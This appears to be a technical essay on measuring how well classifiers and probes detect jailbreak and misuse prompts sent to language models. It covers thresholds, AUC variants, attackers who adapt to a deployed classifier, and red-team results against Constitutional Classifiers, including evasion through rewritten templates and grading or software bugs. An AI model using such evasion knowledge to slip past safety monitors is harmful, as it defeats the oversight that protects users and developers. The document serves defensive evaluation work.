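Adding benign prompts of the same kind doesn't change the expected AUC, but changing the mix of kinds does. The AUC is an average over benign prompts, so each kind counts in proportion to its share of them. Suppose a probe for cyber misuse has an AUC of 0.99 against everyday prompts and 0.70 against questions from people defending their own systems. The overall AUC is 0.98 if 5% of the benign prompts are such questions, and 0.85 if half are.

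Hard examples matter even more at a strict threshold. If questions about defence make up 1% of traffic and the probe flags 10% of them, they alone produce a false positive rate of 0.1%. Kramár and colleagues therefore measured the rate separately for ordinary short prompts, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, lookalikes of this kind spread over several turns, and long prompts from random traffic. When choosing a threshold, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

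A threshold that gives the intended FPR on one set of benign prompts may give a different FPR on another. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, their linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of real user prompts, depending on the language model. They set each threshold on only 200 prompts, but calculated that chance alone would rarely raise the FPR above 9%. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the FPR back to about 5%. On Llama 2, this lowered the probe's average TPR from 95%, measured at four times the intended FPR, to 71%.

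*NormDetect* (2026) reports a similar error at a stricter setting. A detector of machine-generated text flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times the rate its threshold was meant to give. A threshold can also be too strict. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a threshold set on one source of benign prompts caught 3% of the attacks in another data set, compared with the 25% that a threshold fitted to that data would have caught.

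The developer should therefore take the benign pool from the product's recent traffic. If one message in 100,000 is an attack, there is only about a 10% chance that 10,000 unscreened messages include one. It is still worth reading the 10 highest-scoring messages, because the threshold at an FPR of 0.1% depends on those 10 alone.

### Setting a threshold

Leave-pair-out can't provide a threshold, because each of its 9,600 probes scores only one attack and one benign prompt. Holding out one attack at a time and scoring it against a separate benign pool does at least give the TPR at a fixed FPR. With $m$ attacks, $N$ prompts $c_k$ in the pool and a target FPR of $\alpha$, the estimate is the share of held-out attacks that the probes can flag while flagging no more than a share $\alpha$ of the pool:

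$$\widehat{\mathrm{TPR}}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\left\{i : \frac{\#\{k : f_{-i}(c_k) \ge f_{-i}(a_i)\}}{N} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

This estimate is less precise than the AUC because each attack contributes only a yes or a no. If the probes flag 14 of the 20 attacks, the estimated TPR is 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85% by the Wilson method, which *SITO* also uses. If similarities within attack families reduce the effective sample size to eight, the interval is roughly 37% to 90%. Even if the attacks are independent and the probes flag all 20, the lower limit is only 84%.

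The deployed probe needs its own threshold, which the developer can set by scoring the same pool with that probe. This requires no attacks, only benign prompts that were not used in training.

It does take a lot of them. If a classifier flags none of $n$ benign prompts, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is the value of $\alpha$ for which $(1-\alpha)^n = 0.05$. With 480 prompts that is 0.62%, so the developer's original benign set would be too small to establish an FPR of 0.1% even if none of it were needed for training. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the minimum as

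$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true FPR exceeds $\alpha$. For a risk of 5%, an FPR of 0.1% needs 2,995 benign prompts and an FPR of 0.01% needs about 30,000.

The obvious method is to choose the threshold that flags exactly the target share of the pool. Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets with a target of 5%, and the true FPR was above the target about half the time. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better. Their solution is to allow fewer false alarms in the pool than the target implies. For a target of 0.1% and a risk of 5%, the formula they derive gives these limits:

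| Benign prompts in the pool | False alarms allowed | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |

A smaller pool requires a stricter threshold, which lowers the TPR somewhat. To estimate the deployed probe's TPR, the developer should apply the same rule in each of the 20 runs. The guarantee holds only if the pool and future benign traffic come from the same distribution. Judging by Tehabsim and colleagues' results, a mismatch between the two is a bigger worry than the size of the pool.

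### Partial AUC

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. Dividing it by that FPR gives the average TPR over the range. For FPRs up to 1%, the average is 90% for classifier A, about 37.5% for B and 0 for C. This average is also the probability that a random attack outscores a random benign prompt from the highest-scoring 1%. Leave-pair-out can't estimate it either, because finding the top 1% requires ranking many benign prompts with the same probe. The design with a separate pool can estimate it.

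Averaging over a range of FPRs makes the result less dependent on one exact threshold, but it can also change the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison in which two ROC curves for CT scans differed significantly at an FPR of 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%. The developer should therefore fix the range before seeing the results.

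Carrington and colleagues object that the partial AUC treats the two classes unequally, and propose averaging it with the area to the right of the same stretch of curve. This average is easier to relate to the ordinary AUC, but it is less useful to a developer with a fixed limit on false alarms, because that limit restricts only the errors on harmless content.

### Precision-recall curves and the base rate

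A precision-recall curve plots precision against the TPR, also called recall. The area under it, or average precision, is the mean of the precision values at each attack's position in the ranking. Many researchers prefer it to the AUC for rare classes. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because readers misinterpret the FPR. A low FPR can look reassuring even when it produces many false alarms.

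Two papers from 2024 dispute the general preference. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how the two areas weight errors. Let $t$ be the score of a random attack and $P(s>t)$ the share of all examples that score above it. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - E\big[\mathrm{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{average precision} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right].$$

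Dividing by $P(s>t)$ makes average precision give more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking. With 20 attacks and 480 benign prompts, moving an attack up one place past a benign prompt adds 1/9,600 to the AUC, whatever the attack's rank. Average precision rises by 0.025 if the highest-ranked attack moves from second place to first, but by only 0.0001 if the lowest-ranked attack moves from place 101 to place 100.

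McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUC and average precision should depend on which errors matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend the AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for screening where missed cases are serious, and average precision where false positives are the main concern. They also prove that, under certain conditions, average precision favours groups with more positives. In their simulations, which used one group with a base rate of 5% and another with 1%, selecting models by average precision could worsen the ranking within the 1% group. They found 424 papers that call average precision better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation.

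The second paper, *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the base rate. In simulations with 1%, 10% and 50% positives, the AUC of a given classifier stayed the same while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. At one point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with 10% positives and 0.39 with 1%. Subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall areas, or dividing them by it, didn't make them comparable. Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial AUC to readers who care about the top of the ranking.

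*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects models by average precision, a precision-recall measure, because it reflects the top of the ranking. The study warns that average precision values can't be compared across data with different base rates.

That warning matters a great deal for the developer, whose data contain 4% attacks while live traffic may contain 0.001%. At an FPR of 1%, classifier B has a precision of 68% at the first base rate and 0.05% at the second. An average precision calculated on the 500 prompts would be almost useless for predicting precision on live traffic. It is better to estimate the TPR at a fixed FPR and then calculate precision at several plausible base rates. This also addresses Saito and Rehmsmeier's concern about misleading plots, because it makes the number of false alarms clear.

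### Which attacks count

All these measures treat every attack alike, whether or not it would have succeeded. Luo and colleagues tested whether a score trained to detect harmful requests also identifies the jailbreaks that work. They took 100 harmful requests, put each into a jailbreak template and recorded whether Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful output. According to an automated judge, 27 attempts succeeded and 73 failed.

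The score separated these harmful prompts from harmless ones in the same templates with an AUC of 0.803. But when Luo and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones, the AUC was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), so the successful attacks mostly scored lower. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, the filter blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks and 14.8% of the successful ones (four of 27). That was still about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have stopped. At a threshold meant to flag 10%, the filter blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones.

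This result rests on 27 successes against one model. Luo and colleagues also tried other models and stronger attacks, 23 combinations in all. The interval lay entirely below 0.5 in 12 of them and entirely above 0.5 in none. But the combinations share so many requests that Luo and colleagues count them as only about 2.5 independent ones.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found a similar pattern when testing seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, with each monitor set to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts. In the version of the test where the model answered the most requests, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.91. The probe caught 67% of the requests the model refused and 21% of those the model answered. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors relying on similar signs of harm, so that both tend to miss the same requests.

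Training a classifier on whether attacks succeeded may help. Luo and colleagues trained one on the same internal features, and it ranked successful attacks above failed ones with an AUC of 0.930, or 0.875 on templates missing from its training data. But a developer with 20 attacks might have only five successes to train on, and the success labels would apply to one language model and could change with its next version.

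The labels are also uncertain. A second automated judge counted 14 successes where the first had counted 27. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 outputs that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore interpret their TPRs as the share of attack prompts detected, not as the share of harm prevented.

Karne's argument that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing is too strong if the developer also uses flags to find and ban persistent attackers, because failed attempts are useful evidence against them. If the aim is to stop harmful output, the developer should run the 20 attacks against the model, have a person check the replies, and report the TPR separately for the attacks that worked. The probe needs no further training for this, but with five successes the result will be little more than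 a list of which ones the probe caught.

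## Attackers who adapt to the classifier

The proof that leave-pair-out is nearly unbiased assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Attackers can deliberately break this assumption. Once the developer deploys the classifier, people whose prompts it blocks will try other prompts, and the ones that get through will spread. Later attacks then depend on the classifier, and resampling the developer's 20 attacks cannot produce them.

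Let $P_0$ be the distribution behind the labelled attacks, and $P_f$ the distribution of attacks after the developer deploys classifier $f$. Write $\mathrm{AUC}(f, P)$ for the AUC of $f$ on attacks from $P$. Leave-pair-out estimates $\mathrm{AUC}(f, P_0)$, but the developer needs $\mathrm{AUC}(f, P_f)$. Adaptation therefore adds an error of

$$\mathrm{AUC}(f, P_0) - \mathrm{AUC}(f, P_f).$$

More attacks from $P_0$ would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this error. Holding out whole families or data sets doesn't remove it either, because those attacks also existed before the classifier.

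### A model with normal scores

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, attack scores follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. If attackers can lower their scores by $d$, the AUC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2-d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of benign prompts.

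| Reduction in attack scores | Leave-pair-out on the old attacks | True AUC | TPR at FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1% |

The estimate stays at 0.92 (apart from sampling noise) even when the classifier has become useless.

Adaptation can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose that attacks have a mean score of 3 under probe A and 2 under probe B. Leave-pair-out gives A an AUC of 0.98 and B an AUC of 0.92, so the developer deploys A. If A relies on the wording of known jailbreak templates, attackers may be able to rewrite the template and lower their scores by 2.5. If B relies on signs of the harmful request itself, they may be able to lower their scores by only 0.5. A's AUC then falls to 0.64 and B's to 0.86.

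Classifiers like A may be common. In the four language models that Fomin studied, 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts that depended on particular data sets. Attackers can probably change many such features without giving up what they want from the model.

### Classification as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary, with email spam as the main example. They point out that methods for data that change over time don't solve it, because those methods don't let the change depend on the classifier. In their model, the adversary can change malicious examples but not innocent ones. Each change has a cost, and the adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets an example past the filter. If that cost is more than getting through is worth, the adversary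 leaves the example alone, so a spammer won't edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

Suppose that, in the normal-score model, the classifier blocks scores of 2.33 and above, and an attacker gains 1 by getting through but loses 1 for each unit they lower their score. Attackers with scores between 2.33 and 3.33 will move to just below the threshold, and the rest will stay where they are. The TPR falls from 37% to 9%, as it did when all attackers lowered their scores by 1. But the AUC falls by less than 0.002, because the attacks that moved still score higher than almost 99% of benign prompts. Even an AUC calculated on the adapted attacks could therefore hide the damage, so the developer should also measure the TPR at the deployed threshold.

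Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study a similar game in which the designer moves first and anticipates the response. The designer publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A person with features $x$ then changes them to

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big],$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $y$. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person moves only if the cost is less than 2. The designer wants a classifier that is accurate after everyone has moved.

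In the example with a threshold of 2.33, the developer could respond by blocking scores of 1.33 and above. Attackers would then need an original score below 2.33 to get through, and the TPR would return to 37%. But the FPR would rise from 1% to 9%, because ordinary users don't adjust their prompts to avoid the filter. Leave-pair-out can't measure this trade-off, since it depends on what attackers give up by changing their prompts.

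Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard support vector machine even when there was little gaming and the costs they assumed were substantially wrong. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) cites Zhang and Conitzer's result that the usual approach of choosing the classifier with the lowest training error can fail under gaming even in simple cases. In practice, the costs are hard to know. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and benefits, but admit that this is unlikely.

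Keeping the classifier secret makes adaptation harder, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution. Details may leak, and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. A chat service reveals a decision every time it blocks a prompt.

### When retraining catches up

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a more general account that covers any case where deploying a model changes the data. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The quantity that matters after deployment is the performative risk,

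$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. They distinguish this from the decoupled risk, the loss of one model on data produced under another. A leave-pair-out estimate is the AUC counterpart of the decoupled risk, because it tests a new probe on attacks that people wrote under the old safeguards.

How far apart the two quantities are depends on how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues call a map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

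$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,$$

where $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the normal-score model, a similar limit applies directly to the AUC. The density of benign scores never exceeds 0.4, so lowering attack scores by an average of $d$ can reduce the AUC by at most $0.4d$. A reduction of 0.1 therefore costs at most 0.04, and if all attacks move equally it costs only 0.01. A uniform reduction of about a third of a standard deviation lowers the AUC by 0.042, roughly one standard error with 20 attacks.

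Their simulation of credit scoring shows why some classifiers lose more than others. Applicants lower a linear score by changing a set $S$ of features, such as their number of open credit lines, and larger changes carry a disproportionately larger penalty. The best response is to change those features from $x_S$ to $x_S - \varepsilon\theta_S$, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert\theta_S\rVert^2$. A classifier that puts little weight on the changeable features therefore loses little, even if its other weights are large. The formula is only a rough guide for a probe, because attackers choose the text of a prompt and can't set its activations directly.

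The usual response to attackers who adapt is to retrain the classifier on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data are not too sensitive to the model. The resulting model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces would not change it. If the data respond too strongly to the model, retraining can alternate forever between two models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that an algorithm that learns continually reaches stability however the data respond, provided its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

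A stable probe may be the best available against the attacks it provokes and still miss most of them. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but attackers remember what worked before. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says that adversarial attacks can be seen as performative prediction. But *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that this framework assumes the data change smoothly as the model changes, and doesn't model what the people involved want. An attacker who discovers a new technique may change the data suddenly.

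### Attacks that an earlier detector caught

The labelled attacks may be unrepresentative even before attackers adapt to the classifier. Developers often find attacks by reading what an existing detector flagged, so attacks the detector missed never reach the data set.

Suppose that, in the earlier example where attacks have a mean score of 2, an old detector flagged scores of 2.33 and above. It caught 37% of the attacks, and the developer labelled only those. If a new classifier gives the same scores as the old detector, its AUC is 0.997 on the labelled attacks, 0.88 on the attacks the detector missed, and 0.92 on all attacks. Leave-pair-out would give about 0.997, because the old detector flagged every held-out attack too. In practice the two classifiers' scores would differ, which would make the error smaller.

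Malware research has a version of this problem. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) count an Android app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flag it, and leave out apps flagged by one to three. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the hardest cases. A sample can also contain too many hard cases, as it will if a developer labels only attacks that users reported after they got through.

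Labelling a random sample of traffic would avoid the selection, but if one message in 100,000 is an attack, finding 20 would mean reading about two million messages. Searching with a method that makes different mistakes from the classifier requires less reading. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a monitor that starts from harmful replies instead of suspicious prompts, then checks whether the same jailbreak also works with other harmful requests. They decided against using their trained detector to select the cases, because attacks it missed would then never reach the monitor.

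On two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the training data, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of the attacks that produced harmful replies, while the trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Adding attacks found by the monitor would make the developer's sample more representative, although the monitor also misses some kinds of attack.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

Ordinary cross-validation mixes old and new attacks, so a probe may train on an attack from June and be tested on one from March. With a time-ordered split, the probe trains only on earlier examples and is tested on later ones.

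Pendlebury and colleagues evaluated malware classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When they trained on the 2014 apps and tested on the later ones, one classifier's F1 score was 0.58, compared with 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation. Another's was 0.32, compared with 0.83. The scores were lower partly because new malware families kept appearing in the later data.

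Cross-validation also suggested that a neural network and the first classifier were about equally good. The first classifier did better for the first few months of testing, but the network had the higher average F1 over the two test years (0.64 against 0.58). Pendlebury and colleagues also require malware and harmless apps to come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can score well by recognizing the period, for example from newer programming functions. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that performance may be inconsistent over time even with retraining.

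In a newer study of jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues used 3,900 attacks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, and the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining every week on the detector's own predictions kept the TPR at 99.7% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Retraining on human labels gave the same TPR.

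This is encouraging for a developer who can retrain often, but the threat was mild. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. About 3,000 of the attacks also use just 76 jailbreak templates from a public website. The templates were drawn at random, weighted by their popularity at the time, and paired with different harmful requests, so the same ones recur from week to week. Self-labelling also needs enough human labels at the start. With only one week of them, the TPR was 97.3% at an FPR of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when humans labelled the new data too.

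The developer can apply time ordering to 20 attacks by testing each one with a probe trained only on earlier attacks. Number the attacks by date, let $f_{<i}$ be the probe trained on attacks $1$ to $i-1$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_N$ be benign prompts that no probe trained on. Starting after the first ten attacks, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{10N}\sum_{i=11}^{20}\sum_{k=1}^{N} H\big(f_{<i}(a_i)-f_{<i}(c_k)\big).$$

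This calculation takes ten training runs. The estimate reflects the mix of familiar and new families that arrived, so the developer doesn't have to guess that mix. But the estimate uses only ten test attacks, and most of the probes train on far fewer attacks than the deployed probe. Repeating the calculation with the attacks in random order would show how much of any drop comes from the smaller training sets.

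A time-ordered split includes attackers' responses to any earlier safeguards, but not their responses to a probe that hasn't been deployed. The dates also need care, because an attack may have circulated for months before the developer found it.

### Repeating the estimate after each round

Suppose the developer deploys the probe with an estimated AUC of 0.92 and collects 20 new attacks over the next three months. Before retraining, the developer should score the new attacks with the deployed probe. This needs no cross-validation because the probe wasn't trained on them. If the AUC on the new attacks is 0.76, it has dropped by about 0.16, though this estimate is uncertain with only 20 attacks in each round.

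The developer can then add the new attacks to the training set and run leave-pair-out again. An estimate of 0.90 would mean that a retrained probe can separate the attacks from both rounds from benign prompts. The AUC could still be lower in the next round, because attackers haven't responded to the retrained probe yet. If they adapt as successfully as before, it may be closer to 0.74.

In an extreme case, leave-pair-out can overestimate the AUC after every retraining. Suppose attackers can use either of two phrases, and the developer trains each new probe only on the latest round of attacks. The first probe detects phrase X, so attackers switch to phrase Y. The next probe detects Y but not X, so attackers switch back. Leave-pair-out gives an AUC of 1 in every round, but the AUC after deployment is 0.5 each time. Keeping the old attacks in the training set prevents this cycle, but it doesn't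 help if attackers can always find another phrase.

New rounds also have selection bias. If the developer finds new attacks only through the deployed probe, the attacks that evaded it will be missing, and the probe's measured loss will be too small.

### Planning for the worst family

Averaging over families assumes that attackers will keep using them in the same proportions. If attackers can switch freely, they will choose whichever family the probe detects worst. In the earlier example with five families, the average AUC for an unfamiliar family was 0.90, but the AUC for family E was 0.67, which is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

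The lowest of the five family results is still not a lower limit, because attackers may invent something harder to detect than family E. It can also be too pessimistic, because the lowest of five noisy results partly reflects chance. If all five families had a true AUC of 0.90 and their attacks varied independently, as assumed in the earlier standard error calculation, the lowest of the five averages would typically be about 0.78, so a low result for one family does not prove a real weakness.

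### Measuring with human attackers

In adaptive testing, people attack the classifier itself, so the test attacks depend on the classifier, as real attacks would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Anthropic has run the best-documented adaptive tests of harmful-content classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the first Constitutional Classifiers, and 183 actively took part. The prototype protected a model against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten target questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to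 7,417).

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five in the same detail as the unrestricted model. Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on an error in the deployment software, which continued to show text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. An AUC would not have revealed this error or the weaknesses in the grading.

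The strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems. The human attackers faced the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate that would be unacceptable in a product. The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and did well in the automated tests mentioned earlier, but the human attackers never tried to break it. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the old red-team prompts against a version with the improved method, fewer succeeded than against the prototype. They caution that this may not be representative, because nobody had aimed those prompts at the new system.

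In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues closed much of this gap by having people attack four systems that had realistic refusal rates. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
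|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. This low rate doesn't conclusively show an improvement over the previous generation. At that generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 vulnerabilities, and if discoveries were independent, there would be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The systems also protected different language models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payments during the programme.

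Finding no universal jailbreaks in the first programme's 4,720 hours doesn't prove that none exist. If the discovery rate was constant, that result would still be compatible with about six in the next 10,000 hours. The result also depends on who is searching. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

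Government testers have had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that they found weaknesses in its early classifiers, and that one weakness led the company to restructure its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

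A developer with 20 attacks can run a much smaller version of such a test. For each family, the developer trains a probe without that family's four attacks and asks testers to revise those attacks until they score lower. Someone else checks that the revised attacks would still cause harm. Comparing scores before and after revision gives a rough estimate of $d$, the score reduction in the normal-score model. A developer choosing between two classifiers should have testers spend equal time on each, because otherwise the one they attacked less will look more robust.

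### When adaptation is slow or costly

Leave-pair-out remains useful if most attackers copy existing attacks and the developer retrains faster than those attacks change. In Piet and colleagues' data, the fixed detector's miss rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month on average, so an estimate would have stayed roughly right for several weeks. Leave-pair-out is even better suited to a detector used once on stored conversations, because attackers can't revise what they have already written. They may already have adapted to a similar detector, though, if they knew about one when they wrote.

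Adaptation is also limited because evading a classifier can make the model's answers less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasive strategies on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without them, but only 49% with one strategy and 32.3% with the other. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a sample of their red-team prompts to a model without safety training. Only about 16% of the prompts obtained the harmful information, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifier. But the difference between Cunningham and colleagues' two strategies suggests that attackers may find less damaging ones with practice.

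Attackers also need time to find a working attack, and the amount varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, puts the effort at about five hours for biological misuse on one model and notes that it differs between kinds of harm. Five hours may deter a curious person, but not someone planning serious harm.

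If 90% of attackers in the normal-score model reuse old attacks and the other 10% adapt, lowering their scores by 2, the overall AUC falls only from 0.92 to 0.88. The AUC for those who adapt is 0.50, and they may be the attackers the developer most needs to stop.
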